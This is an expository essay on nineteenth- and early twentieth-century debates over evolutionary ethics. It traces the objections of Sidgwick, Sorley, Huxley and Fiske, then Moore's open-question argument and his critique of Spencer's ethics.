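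Counting the rows does not settle which society is better. Port wins three out of five, but replacing the number of occupations with the length of life would give Valley the majority. Two biologists could agree on an explanation for every figure in the table, including why city families are small and why farmers are more cheerful, and still disagree about which society is better. Fitness and organisation do not always go together in nature either, since a parasite can be simply organised and still fit.

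One of the standards may still be correct, but calling it the evolutionary one is not a reason to choose it, since defenders of the rival standards can say the same of theirs. Spencer and Stephen did give a reason, that life is worth preserving only if it is not miserable. Anyone who accepts that reason can use biology to find out which ways of living make people happy, without assuming that the more evolved society is better.

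## Objections before Moore: Sidgwick, Sorley and Huxley (1876–1893)

Henry Sidgwick criticised evolutionary ethics before its best-known books came out. His paper "The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice" appeared in the first issue of *Mind* in January 1876, more than a year before Clifford's "Cosmic Emotion" and three years before Spencer's *Data of Ethics*. Sidgwick worked from Darwin, Spencer's earlier books and the French philosopher Auguste Comte. Sorley could also discuss Clifford, Stephen and Spencer's finished theory in *On the Ethics of Naturalism* (1885), which was based on his 1884 Edinburgh lectures. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, joined the critics in 1893 with his Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics".

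Sidgwick, Sorley and Huxley raise four kinds of objection: that explaining a moral belief does not justify it, that evolution has no clear direction for us to follow, that evolutionary standards lead to wrong moral judgments, and that these standards derive their appeal from some other value, such as pleasure.

Sidgwick began by separating evolution as history from evolution as justification. As history, it gives a probable explanation of the past. As justification, it would also show that reason ought to approve of what happened. A lawyer can explain how a family came to own an estate without showing that they deserve it. Sidgwick accepted evolution only as history, but he thought that defending this view would take a separate essay, so he did not rely on it. Instead he took five propositions that people ran together under the one word "evolution", and asked what each implied about how to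 act:

1. All living things, including moral beings, have come from earlier ones by small changes.
2. Life advances towards more of certain characteristics, and these characteristics are good.
3. The good of a living thing consists in preserving itself and its kind.
4. More highly organised life is happier, so promoting it is the way to increase happiness.
5. Moral feelings evolved as nature's means to the general happiness.

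### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Sidgwick accepted common descent but argued that it has almost no bearing on ethics. If we trace our ancestors back far enough, we reach a creature with no moral consciousness, so the moral faculty must have developed from something simpler. But so did every moral principle anyone has held. The belief that lying is always wrong and the belief that we may lie to save a life both have a natural history, so having a history can't show which is true.

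He also rejected the sceptical view that we should distrust our moral faculty because it evolved. All our faculties evolved, including those that naturalists used to discover evolution, so the same reasoning would make us distrust the theory of evolution on which the argument depends. People came to understand higher mathematics long after they had moral beliefs, and nobody trusts mathematics less because it developed later.

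Sidgwick suggested that people cared so much about the origin of conscience because of Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. Earlier moralists had treated conscience as a way of perceiving right and wrong, and its history mattered to them no more than the history of our perception of space matters to a geometer. After Butler, people thought of conscience more as an impulse with a special claim to be obeyed. Its authority then seemed to depend on its origin, as a king's does on his descent, and a humble origin looked like evidence that the authority was illegitimate.

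Sorley agreed with Sidgwick that anyone who attacks a belief by explaining its origin must show that causes of that kind tend to produce false beliefs. The fact that a pupil learned the date of a battle from his teacher doesn't discredit his belief, unless the teacher made the dates up. Sorley thought that the history of a moral feeling might still show how widely to apply it. Suppose villagers think it wrong to sell land outside the family, and this feeling arose when land was their only security in old age. If some of them move to a town and have pensions, that history helps them see what the rule protected, though they still have to decide whether that is worth protecting.

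Huxley gave the most famous version of the objection. He thought that evolutionists were on the right track in explaining the moral feelings, but that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". If a feeling's natural origin were a reason to favour it, we would have equal reason to favour sympathy and cruelty, since both have natural causes. Anyone who prefers sympathy must therefore have some other reason. Huxley compared this with beauty, and said that a complete explanation of our sense of beauty would not make a beautiful thing seem any more or less beautiful.

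Clifford could have replied that selection produced the two feelings in different ways, since he thought that competition between individuals favoured selfishness and competition between tribes favoured conscience. This would let us sort our motives by origin, but it would not give us a reason to side with the tribe. Spencer had a better reply. He said that *more evolved* conduct is better, not that everything that evolves is good, so he could rank a thief's conduct low.

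Sidgwick found a similar gap in the hope that evolution would reconcile utilitarians with people who trust their moral feelings. Spencer thought that these feelings store up our ancestors' experience of what brings pleasure and pain. Suppose a man feels that he must keep a promise, but calculates that breaking it would do more good. He could argue that the feeling contains ages of experience and that his own calculation is unreliable, but he could equally argue that calculation is the latest stage of the same process and that open reasoning is better than old reasoning in the form of instinct. Knowing that the feeling and the calculation have the same origin does not help him choose between them.

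Clifford's 1877 account has the same difficulty, though Sidgwick could not have had that account in mind. Clifford called action good when conscience prompts it and reason guides it, but did not explain what to do when the two disagree. He could have said that reason should correct conscience by working out what the community needs. The community's needs would then be the standard, as they had been in 1875.

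Predicting a development does not justify aiming at it. The German sociologist Albert Schäffle thought we could foresee the next stage of social development and should make it our end. Sorley replied that this confuses two meanings of "end", a stopping point and an aim. The end of a patient's illness may be death, but a doctor does not aim at it. Sorley added that if the next stage is bound to come, aiming at it makes no difference, and if aiming does make a difference, we can't be sure that it will come. Here he overlooks that a harvest may be certain because the farmers are certain to work for it. But they work because they want to eat, and predicting the harvest would not give them that reason.

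These arguments show that neither a criterion nor a definition of goodness follows from the origin claim alone. They don't refute either one. More organised societies might still be better, but we would need another reason to think so.

### Which direction is forward?

If we ought to help evolution along, we need to know where it is going. Sidgwick observed that the thinkers most confident of having found the law of progress disagreed completely about what came next. Comte held that as people's work became more specialised, the government would have to regulate them more. Spencer held that the government should do little except enforce contracts and stop people interfering with one another. He supported this by comparing society to an organism, but Sidgwick noted that the country's most eminent living morphologist, almost certainly Huxley, held the opposite view.

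Even those who accept Spencer's formula have to decide whose development counts. A workshop where each man makes one part of a watch is more differentiated than one where each makes whole watches, but its men do less varied work. Sidgwick thought that the same conflict affected relations between rich and poor, between governors and governed, and between the sexes. History did not show how to settle it, because societies had become more specialised while also giving more recognition to equal rights. An ancient caste society, where a man's place in society was his whole existence, was in some respects more differentiated than Victorian England.

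Sidgwick argued that because individuals feel pleasure and pain, nobody should sacrifice their happiness to a higher form of society. Spencer would have agreed, but neither could have derived this conclusion from the evolutionary formula. Clifford's six marks raise the same difficulty, since they include both individuality and social connection.

Sorley examined three features of evolution that might serve as the aim of conduct: adaptation to the environment, growing complexity and the increase of life. Every living thing needs some adaptation, but he thought it a poor aim because people can adapt by wanting less. Tenants who stop minding the damp in their rooms have adapted to it. They could repair the roof instead, but adaptation gives them no reason to prefer repairs to resignation, since either would bring them into harmony with their rooms. Sorley remarked that reformers often have to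 create wants in people before they can help them. Very simple animals can also fit their surroundings closely. Sorley's example was the polyp, which Clifford had cited as a low organism.

Spencer could reply that he used complete adaptation to describe an ideal society, not to guide people now. Sorley found the description almost empty. For private life, Spencer's ideal code required little more than that people replace what their bodies used up, balance activity with rest, marry and have children. Sorley also doubted that perfectly adapted people would be happy. Spencer had written that perfectly automatic action involves no feeling, and such people might do more and more things automatically. They would avoid the pain of failure but lose the pleasure of struggling and succeeding. Spencer partly escaped this objection by admitting that human beings would never be completely adapted.

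Sorley thought that attempts to define "increase of life" were circular, though the phrase sounds more promising. He examined one by Edith Simcox, whose *Natural Law* (1877) he considered the most penetrating work of its kind. Simcox started with a lasting pressure that people feel on their wills, left by ancestors who had acted rightly more often than wrongly. But bad impulses last too, and Darwin had remarked that the wish for another man's property is as persistent as any desire.

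Simcox therefore needed an outward standard to pick out the right impulses. She proposed the perfection of the human type as one such standard. Sorley objected that we know what a typical bow is because archers use bows to shoot straight and far, but human beings are not for anybody's use. If "typical" means average, then by this standard everyone should stay average. Simcox also spoke of an abundance and variety of vital power. Sorley asked which powers counted, and the answer he found in her book was the combination that harmonises the greatest number of our strongest tendencies. The standard therefore depended on the strong impulses it was supposed to sort. Sorley mockingly summed up the resulting morality as "Blessed is he that continueth where he is," since these impulses are left over from the past.

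An unclear direction is mainly a problem for a criterion, because we can't use a test with no definite result to identify which things are good. It is less of a problem for a definition, since people can refer to a property they can't detect. Water was H2O before any chemist could analyse it. But a writer who can't say which property "increase of life" refers to hasn't yet given a definition that could be true or false.

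### Where the standards go wrong

Survival is a clearer standard than increase of life, but Sidgwick thought it plainly the wrong one. He started with Darwin's definition of the general good and asked in a footnote what Darwin meant by "perfect" faculties. Either the word meant something more than fitness to survive, in which case Darwin had brought in a second standard without explaining it, or it added nothing. Sidgwick therefore left it out and considered what would follow if the good were simply preservation.

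Two equally numerous species would then be equally good, unless one had better prospects. An older species would usually seem better, because we have more evidence that it can last, although people generally call older species lower. Horseshoe crabs, whose relatives are far older than ours, would therefore have a strong claim to be better than humans. Among humans, a high birth rate would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. Sidgwick accepted that people must live before they can live well, and that nothing can make up for a society's inability to survive. But it doesn't follow that every improvement is an improvement in the ability to survive.

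Clifford could have replied that a community's advantage in the struggle depends on the quality of its citizens as well as their number. That would help while honest and intelligent communities were winning, but if a community came to win by having enormous families and neglecting everything else, that would be good by his standard too. Sorley added in a footnote that if conscience's only function is to preserve society in the struggle, as Clifford held, it can't prescribe duties towards all mankind.

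Sorley made a similar objection to complexity as a measure of moral authority. Spencer had written that acts with more complex motives and more involved thoughts generally have higher authority. Sorley tested this on Britain's recent wars against the Zulus and the Afghans, which he expected Spencer to condemn. Sympathy with people who are losing their land is a fairly simple feeling, while concern for "British interests" combines thoughts about trade, the balance of power and national prestige. By Spencer's rule, the war party's motives would therefore have the higher authority.

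Spencer also gave more authority to feelings about remote and widespread consequences. He used this to explain why a man should not support his family by fraud, since respect for property protects many more people than the family. Sorley answered that a man who wastes his fortune on a foolish enterprise may also be thinking of remote and widespread consequences. By Spencer's test, his feelings would then have more authority than those of a man who uses his money to feed his children.

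Spencer had some defence, because he claimed only that the rule held on average and had warned readers not to separate it from his other conclusions. His full standard was the greatest total of life, which rescues his theory by no longer using complexity as the deciding test.

Sorley cited Clifford's 1868 account of "better" as another version of the complexity standard. That is slightly unfair, since one of Clifford's six marks is being more social, which he took to include sympathy. Clifford could have used that mark to prefer the opponents of the wars, but then their sympathy would make them better, not their complexity.

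These objections are more serious than the others because they count against both the criterion and the definition. A determined defender could accept that the crabs are better than we are. But neither Spencer nor Clifford could have accepted this comfortably, because they expected their standards to agree with most of what thoughtful people already believed.

### Huxley, Fiske and the cosmic process

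In his lecture Huxley said that moral progress consists in fighting the struggle for existence, a stronger claim than that the struggle is an unreliable guide. By the "cosmic process" he meant the way nature works, chiefly the struggle that eliminates creatures less suited to their circumstances. In human societies the fittest in this sense tend to be the strongest and most self-assertive, whereas the morally best people restrain themselves and help others, including those who would lose the struggle. A society can therefore become morally better only by checking the struggle at every step.

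Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew much colder, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Nobody would call this an improvement, though natural selection would have worked as usual.

Huxley's lecture surprised its audience. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought it sounded like a recantation, coming from such a pioneer of evolution. Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), worried that if human society had to fight the universe, it might "get the worst of it". But society could be right to fight even if it were sure to lose, just as doctors are right to treat patients who will all die eventually.

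A more serious objection is that humans are part of nature, so morality must belong to the process that Huxley wanted to fight. In the preface to *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays*, he admitted that he had wrongly assumed he did not need to repeat some of his older arguments, and he added a long introduction to the lecture. There he compared society to a garden. A gardener keeps out weeds, waters delicate plants and gives each one room, so they no longer have to struggle. If he stops, the weeds come back. The gardener is as natural as the weeds, but he still works against what would happen without him. In a note to the lecture, Huxley also gave the example of a steam engine's governor, which is part of the engine but limits its speed.

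In *Through Nature to God* (1899), John Fiske, an American historian, follower of Spencer and friend of Huxley, took the view that Huxley had conceded the whole case in the note. The book contains the reply Fiske first gave at Harvard in June 1895. He pointed out that Huxley had used "cosmic process" as if it meant only natural selection. Fiske agreed that survival of the fittest has no relation to moral ends, but thought that the whole process of evolution does. If so, the dispute is partly about a phrase, as Fiske recognised, since Huxley could have said "struggle for existence" throughout and kept his argument.

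Fiske's own account of morality begins with the long dependence of human infants. Once natural selection favoured intelligence over strength in our ancestors, Fiske argued, their young had more to learn after birth and needed care for longer. A mother would have a second and a third child while the first still depended on her, so her affection became permanent. Fathers got used to defending the same wife and children, and families grew into clans. Since a clan full of helpless children could not survive being broken up, the clans that lasted were those whose members put the clan before themselves. People then had a standard of conduct outside their own wishes, which Fiske took to be the beginning of morality.

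This account adds to Clifford's story of tribal competition by explaining how people came to care for one another before tribes fought. Fiske also presented the end of the dinosaurs as a victory of mammals and motherly affection over selfish brutes, but scientists now attribute their extinction mainly to an asteroid, and fossils show that some dinosaurs sat on their eggs.

Even if Fiske was right about human infancy, he did not answer Huxley's argument about the thief and the murderer. Huxley never denied that sympathy evolved. By Fiske's own account, warfare between clans also bred fierce warriors and destroyed clans that fought badly. The feelings of a nurse and a raider both come from clan life, so we cannot use the clan's history to decide which person is better.

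Spencer could have replied more usefully that he and Huxley admired much the same behaviour, since the conduct he called most evolved was peaceful and helpful. They disagreed mainly about whether evolution would lead to it. Spencer expected it to, while Huxley expected the fight against our inherited nature to last as long as the world does. Huxley's argument does much more damage to Clifford's 1875 standard, because Clifford had made advantage in the struggle for existence the test of a good conscience.

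### Borrowed values

Sidgwick doubted that anybody would deliberately maintain that a more complex animal is better simply because it is more complex, though people often speak as if it were. He thought they value complexity because it brings something else, usually happiness. As a utilitarian, he agreed with them, and he accepted that more highly organised beings are happier on the whole. But some intense lives are intensely painful, and he thought it was often better to judge development by pleasure than the reverse. Someone choosing between learning the violin and learning Greek, for example, will find it easier to tell which she enjoys more than which makes her more highly organised.

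Spencer accepted happiness as the ultimate end, so much of his theory survives the objection. It counts against someone who says that being good simply *is* being more evolved, because on that view nobody would need to check whether evolved life was pleasant before calling it good. Being more evolved can still serve as a criterion of good conduct, but whether evolved conduct is a reliable sign of happiness then depends on evidence.

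Sorley argued that Spencer could not keep even this arrangement steady, because his theory wavered between pleasure and activity. His argument has four steps:

1. "Promote life" is too vague to guide anyone, so the evolutionist explains that the best life is the one with the most pleasure.
2. According to Spencer, any activity that is compatible with staying alive will become pleasant if people continue it long enough.
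3. Over many generations, then, people could come to enjoy almost any way of life, and nobody can pick out the pleasantest except by saying that it will be the one with the most successful activity.
4. But more activity is just more life, which is what pleasure was supposed to explain.

Sorley allowed that pleasure could still guide an individual or a family, whose habits will change less. His argument is a good one against planning the happiness of remote descendants, but it does not show that pleasure and activity are the same. If people can learn to enjoy both farming and factory work, they may still enjoy farming more. Spencer could also say that a pleasure is something people feel, whether or not anyone can predict it. So the circle is a problem for Spencer's criterion over long periods, but it does not refute the view that pleasure is the good.

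Fiske borrowed a different value, the perfecting of human character. He rejected happiness as the goal of evolution because he thought a completely happy world might be stagnant. He believed that people form a strong character only by struggling, which explained to him why evolution had been so slow and painful. He called such a character the reflected image of God. He also acknowledged, in passing, that he was assuming higher life to be desirable in itself, "as we all do". Someone who does not share his belief in God can accept every step of his account, from the long infancy to the clan, and still think that a kinder world with less struggle would be better.

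## Moore's open-question argument and his case against Spencer (1903)

Sidgwick, Sorley and Huxley had found different faults in different evolutionary standards. G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, thought a single mistake lay behind most of these standards and most other moral philosophy. He explained the mistake in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and looked for it in Spencer's work in the second, *Naturalistic Ethics*.

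Moore wanted to settle what goodness is before asking which things have it. He therefore separated "good", the adjective, from "the good", meaning everything to which the adjective applies. He believed that philosophers could define the good, perhaps by showing that intelligence and nothing else is good. Such a definition is a criterion claim that covers every case. He denied only that anyone could define good itself, and so rejected the definition claim.

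### Good, yellow and the parts of a horse

Moore distinguished three things people may be doing when they define "horse". They may be announcing how they intend to use the word. They may be reporting how English speakers use it, as a dictionary does. Or they may be describing the parts of a horse, such as its four legs, heart and liver, and how they are arranged. He accepted that "good" can be defined in the first two ways, since anyone can look up the German for it. He thought it could not be defined in the third way, because goodness has no parts.

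We can explain a complex thing to people who have never come across it. Moore's example was the chimaera, a monster with a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing from its back and a snake for a tail. A listener who knows about goats, snakes and lionesses can picture the animal from this description. Nobody can explain yellow this way to a man blind from birth. A physicist can tell him which light waves reach the eye when people look at a lemon, but Moore held that these waves are not what we mean by "yellow". People would never have discovered the waves if they had not first noticed the colour.

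Moore thought that philosophers had confused goodness with something that accompanies it, like someone who confuses the colour yellow with the light waves that produce it. He accepted that all good things may well share some other property, and that ethics should try to find it. Philosophers commit the naturalistic fallacy when they claim that this property is goodness itself. An orange is both yellow and sweet, but nobody concludes that "yellow" means "sweet".

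The name "naturalistic fallacy" is misleading, because the mistake has little to do with nature. Moore said that it would be just as bad if goodness were a natural object, and that he did not care what people called it. He also found it in philosophers who defined good by reference to a reality beyond all experience, so anyone who says that "good" means "willed by God" commits it too. The word "fallacy" is also misleading, because it usually refers to a bad step in an argument. Moore was objecting to the identification of good with something else, and he still had to show that this identification was false.

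One of his reasons concerns two people who define "good" differently, one as "pleasant" and the other as "desired". The second tries to refute the first by showing that people often desire things other than pleasure. The first can accept this as psychology and keep his definition. Moore compared them to two men who define a triangle, one as a circle and the other as a straight line, where the second's only proof is that a straight line is not a circle. If they reply that they are arguing about how most people use the word, then neither has given anyone a reason to act, since what most people call an action is no reason to do it. An evolutionist who defined good as more life and another who defined it as equilibrium would be in the same position, because they could argue over examples such as oysters and cities without disagreeing about how anyone should live.

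### The argument of section 13

Moore's best-known argument, in the thirteenth section of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, works by elimination. Either "good" stands for something simple, or it stands for something complex and analysable, or it means nothing at all. Moore tried to rule out the last two.

Moore argued against the view that good is complex by taking a definition he thought fairly plausible, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. This definition improves on "good means desired" in the case of a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't. He desires to smoke but does not desire to desire it, so the definition does not make smoking good.

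Moore then asked, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" This is as easy to understand as "Is A good?", and we seem to be asking for the same kind of information about the desire to desire A as we first asked for about A. If the definition were correct, we could replace "good" with "something we desire to desire", and the question would become whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A. But a young man from a family of soldiers who wishes that he wanted to fight may wonder whether this is a good wish to have. He isn't wondering about a desire four layers deep, and might not be able to follow a question about one.

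Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good. But he thought that our understanding what it means to doubt this shows that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different ideas.

Moore's discussion of the view that "good" means nothing is less clear. The view he actually considers is that "good" adds no idea of its own, so that a person who says "Pleasure is the good" is thinking only of pleasure. He answers that anyone who asks whether pleasure is good will notice that they aren't asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore needs this part of the argument because he considers pleasure, like yellow, to be simple, so showing that good is not complex would not rule out that good is pleasure.

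Moore did not address the possibility that moral words express feelings rather than name a property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he encountered this view late in life in the work of C. L. Stevenson. He first conceded that it had as good a claim to be true as his own, but soon returned to his old position.

Even if both parts of the argument succeed, they do not show that goodness is non-natural, because a simple property may be natural. Moore offered a separate test for whether a property is natural. He thought that natural properties could exist in time by themselves and that natural objects consist of such properties, but he could not imagine goodness existing except as a property of something. The test is poor because it is just as hard to imagine roundness existing without any round thing, and roundness is as clearly natural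 as any property. Moore later drafted a preface for a second edition, which he never finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he admitted many flaws in his presentation there but still believed the conclusion.

### The argument in two stages

Moore tended to assume that whatever is true of the concept of goodness is also true of the property. He therefore ran together two steps that later philosophers have separated. Let *N* stand for any property that someone proposes as a definition of good. The first stage runs from the openness of a question to a difference of meaning:

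1. If "good" means the same as "*N*", nobody who understands both words and knows that a thing is *N* can sensibly ask whether it is good.
2. People who understand both words and know that a thing is *N* can sensibly ask whether it is good.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as "*N*".

The second stage runs from a difference of meaning to a difference of property:

4. If "good" and "*N*" differ in meaning, then being good and being *N* are different properties.
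5. So being good is not the same thing as being *N*.

"He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is a closed question because the answer follows from the meaning of "bachelor". Anyone who asks it seriously hasn't understood the word. "It is pleasant, but is it good?" is open, because a person can understand both words and still want an answer.

A question is open in Moore's sense if the meanings of its words do not settle the answer, even if the answer is obvious. Nobody hesitates over whether a child's agony is bad, but the question is open because knowing what "agony" and "bad" mean is not enough to answer it.

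The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Moore put the argument in two slightly different ways. If "better" meant "more organised", a lecturer who said that more organised societies are better would be telling her audience only that more organised societies are more organised. A critic who said that some society had become more organised without becoming better would be contradicting himself. Yet the lecturer's claim seems to need evidence, and the critic's seems to make sense.

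The argument deals with one definition at a time. Moore told his readers to repeat the experiment with each suggested definition until they became expert at noticing the difference, and so to conclude that no definition can succeed. A long run of failures is a reason to expect the next definition to fail, but it does not prove that it will.

The open-question test can also be used against non-naturalists, including Moore himself. In *Principia Ethica* he defined what a person ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell objected in 1904 that "we ought to do what will produce the most good" would then mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore accepted the objection, and in *Ethics* (1912) he treated "ought" as a separate idea.

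Later critics have attacked both stages. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had assumed the second premise without proving it. Since the 1970s others have denied the fourth, on the grounds that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning although water is H2O.

### Testing the evolutionary definitions

Suppose three brothers smuggle tobacco in a small boat. Twenty years later their business has forgers, drivers, accountants and lookouts, none of whom could manage without the others. Its parts have become more different from one another and more closely connected, so it has advanced in both of Spencer's ways. An investigator who knows all this can still sensibly ask whether the business is any better than it was, so "better" does not mean "more organised".

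Most people would add that the business has become worse. If they are right, organisation is not a reliable sign of improvement either. But this second conclusion follows from the counterexample, not from the openness of the question, which counts only against a definition. Sidgwick had used counterexamples to argue that survival was the wrong standard, and it is easy to credit Moore's argument with conclusions that depend on counterexamples instead.

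The question "This is free action from within, but is it good?" sounds less open than the question about organisation, because "free" is a word of praise. Moore discussed a similar case, health. In ordinary speech, calling something healthy implies that it is good. But if a doctor defines health scientifically, as the normal state of an organism, it is an open question whether health in that sense is good. Answering that question by using the ordinary sense would be like arguing that an Irish joke and a farm animal are the same thing because both are called "bull". Clifford's idea of freedom applies even to a sprouting bean. Once we replace "free" with "starting from inside the organism", hardly anyone will think that the words settle whether the action is good.

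Clifford's full account of 1877 adds that conscience prompts the action and reason guides it. A father whose religion forbids medicine might examine his conscience, think the matter through for a whole night, and refuse to send for a doctor when his son has a fever. Two neighbours could agree about how he reached the decision, yet one says that he did a good thing, though it ended terribly, and the other that he did a bad thing sincerely. Neither has misunderstood a word, so "good" does not mean "prompted by conscience and guided by reason". But the fact that the question is open does not settle which neighbour is right, so Clifford's account could still be a correct criterion.

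Leslie Stephen's standard of social health has the same misleading appeal as freedom. "This society is healthy, but is it good?" sounds odd until we define health. If health is the power to recover from famines and invasions, a slave-owning empire may have been very healthy.

The question "This raises fitness, but is it good?" is the plainest case, because biological "fitness" is not a word of praise. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm with his patients may father dozens of children, giving him a fitness few men match. Someone can know exactly what fitness is, and how much the doctor has gained, without knowing whether his deception was good. Nearly everyone will say it was not, so the case also counts against fitness as a criterion of goodness.

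A defender could add requirements to the definition, such as organisation, conscience and concern for everyone affected. That makes it harder to think of something that meets the definition and isn't good. But Moore chose "what we desire to desire" as his example precisely because complicated definitions look plausible. A long definition can also hide the word it was supposed to explain. If "concern for everyone affected" means *proper* concern, the question may well be closed, but only because the definition already contains a moral judgement.

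### Hume's gap and the appeal to nature

PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* distinguishes three claims that philosophers have called the "naturalistic fallacy." One is that we can define moral concepts in other terms, and another is that moral properties are identical with complex properties of some other kind. These two claims correspond to the two stages of Moore's argument. The third is that we can derive conclusions about what ought to be from premises that are only about what is.

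David Hume questioned this last claim in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that moralists started with statements about God or human affairs and then, without explanation, moved to statements about what people ought to do. Suppose an engineer argues, "The bridge is unsafe, so the council ought to close it." Her conclusion does not follow until she adds that the council ought to protect people who cross. She has left out a premise, but she has not made the mistake Moore describes, because she has not defined anything. A theologian who defines "good" as "willed by God" does make that mistake, even if he never tells anyone what to do.

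Hume's and Moore's objections are easy to confuse because a correct definition of "better" would let us infer values from facts, at least where goodness is concerned. If "better" meant "more evolved", the fact that peaceful conduct is more evolved would by itself entail that it is better. An evolutionist who is asked to justify Hume's step from "is" to "ought" may therefore reply that this is what "better" means, but he then has to answer Moore's objection to the definition.

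The philosophers John Teehan and Christopher diCarlo observe that people debating evolution and ethics often invoke the naturalistic fallacy in Hume's sense. Their example is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that evolutionary research can at most explain how certain values might have arisen, and cannot show that they are valid. Like Sidgwick and Huxley before him, Gould was warning against treating an explanation of a value's origin as a justification for it. That warning is sound whether or not anyone can define "good".

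Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, describes Hume as holding that values are projections of natural human desires, and that moral values are projections of desires for the common good. This is consistent with Hume's point about "is" and "ought", since a person's desires may explain her moral judgements without being premises from which those judgements follow. Moore, by contrast, thought that things are good or bad regardless of what anyone desires.

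Another mistake is to suppose that whatever is natural is good. Moore discussed this when he examined the old advice to live according to nature. If everything natural were good, nothing would be bad, since bad things such as cholera are natural too. People who give this advice must therefore mean only some part of nature, and Moore thought they usually meant either what is normal or what is necessary for life.

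Moore argued that neither the normal nor the necessary is a satisfactory guide to what is good. Socrates and Shakespeare were not normal. He complained that some recent books had tried to discourage genius by showing that it is a kind of disease. He argued that they had shown only that the common opinion that genius is good conflicts with the common opinion that health is good, and that neither opinion has more authority than the other. He accepted that some of us might sometimes "take a lesson from the cow". But he saw no reason to think that what we need in order to live is better than what we need in order to study metaphysics, since life might be worth living only because it allows us to study metaphysics.

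A shopper who buys a herbal remedy because it is natural may be making a much simpler mistake. She thinks that natural things are safe, overlooking poisonous plants such as deadly nightshade. She can think this without believing that "good" *means* "natural", and in that case she has not identified goodness with anything. Moore himself blurred this distinction by calling it fallacious to argue that a thing is good because it is natural, whatever the arguer takes "good" to mean.

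### Moore's examination of Spencer

Moore reserved the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the view that we ought to go where evolution is heading simply because it is heading there. He took Spencer as his example because Spencer was the best-known writer of this kind, but admitted that he was not the clearest case. Moore thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau, whose ideal was "Expansion and intensity of life", committed the fallacy more openly.

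Moore first argued that Darwin's theory gave evolutionary ethics no support. Like Huxley, he pointed out that the fittest are only the fittest to survive, and that on a colder earth they might be creatures we think far lower than ourselves. He also mentioned the belief that "higher races" had outlived lower ones such as the native peoples of North America, and remarked, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." That may explain who survived, but it is no evidence that the survivors were better.

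Moore's main charge concerns a passage at the end of *The Evolution of Conduct*, the second chapter of Spencer's *Data of Ethics*. Spencer wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as people become less warlike, stop injuring one another and begin to cooperate. He called this one of the "implications of the Evolution-Hypothesis". Moore replied that Spencer had tried to prove only that peaceful and cooperative conduct is *more evolved*. The conclusion adds an ethical sanction that was not in any of the premises.

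Moore thought Spencer could have overlooked so large a gap only if he at least sometimes assumed that being more evolved and being better were the same thing. He called Spencer's language "extremely loose" and claimed only that this assumption had influenced Spencer, not that it was his considered view.

Moore then found a different theory in Spencer's next chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, where Spencer made the case for more evolved conduct depend on whether life is pleasant on the whole. Moore observed that, on that view, no conduct is better *because* it is more evolved. The degree of evolution can be at most a criterion of better conduct, and only if someone can show that more evolved life is always pleasanter, which Moore thought extremely difficult.

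Moore also doubted that Spencer was a consistent hedonist. Spencer seemed to think that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one way of living gives a person 600 units of life, measured in Spencer's way by length and breadth, with one unit of pleasure in each. Another gives 400 units of life with two units of pleasure in each. Both lives are pleasant on the whole, but the first contains more life and the second more pleasure, 800 units against 600. A hedonist must therefore prefer the second. If Spencer preferred the first, he would be valuing the amount of life for its own sake.

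Spencer's text supports both readings. He wrote in one passage that anyone who thinks life good on balance must approve of conduct that fosters it, which suggests that the two conditions are enough. Soon afterwards he wrote that conduct is good or bad "according as its total effects are pleasurable or painful", and by that test the shorter and more pleasant life is better. Moore had found a looseness in Spencer's theory, but he had not shown that Spencer consistently believed more life is better regardless of how it feels.

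Moore also rejected Spencer's reasons for making pleasure the end. Spencer claimed that all optimists and pessimists judge life by its pleasures and pains, which Moore called obviously false. Spencer also argued that it would be absurd to call painful conduct good and pleasant conduct bad. Moore replied that this would show only that pleasure is good, and pain bad, as far as they go. Someone who values knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure can agree that toothache is bad. Moore suspected that Spencer saw an absurdity because he took "good" to mean simply "pleasant" or "productive of pleasure". That would make Spencer a naturalistic hedonist, who committed the naturalistic fallacy about pleasure even if he did not commit it about evolution.

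Moore's other objection does not depend on the meaning of "good". He complained that Spencer treated evolution from lower to higher as a law of nature, like gravity. Natural selection is a law, in that certain results follow whenever certain conditions hold. The rise of human beings was a historical event, which happened only because conditions on earth were favourable for a time. In other conditions the same law would produce degeneration or our extinction. Moore thought people respected evolution because they took it for a law of nature, and respected laws of nature partly because they counted this welcome process among them.

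### Did Moore misread a hedonist?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, David Weinstein writes that Moore was wrong to accuse Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy. He presents Spencer as a liberal utilitarian who used evolution to explain the origin of people's sense of justice and to find out which rules make people happy. In 1863 Spencer protested to John Stuart Mill at being taken for an opponent of utilitarianism, telling him that happiness was the ultimate end of morality, though people should not aim at it directly. He also told Huxley that "fittest" and "best" were not equivalent. Other philosophers of the time read Spencer the same way. A. G. Sinclair, who compared him with Sidgwick in a German book of 1907, concluded that Spencer was an evolutionary hedonist and not an ethical evolutionist.

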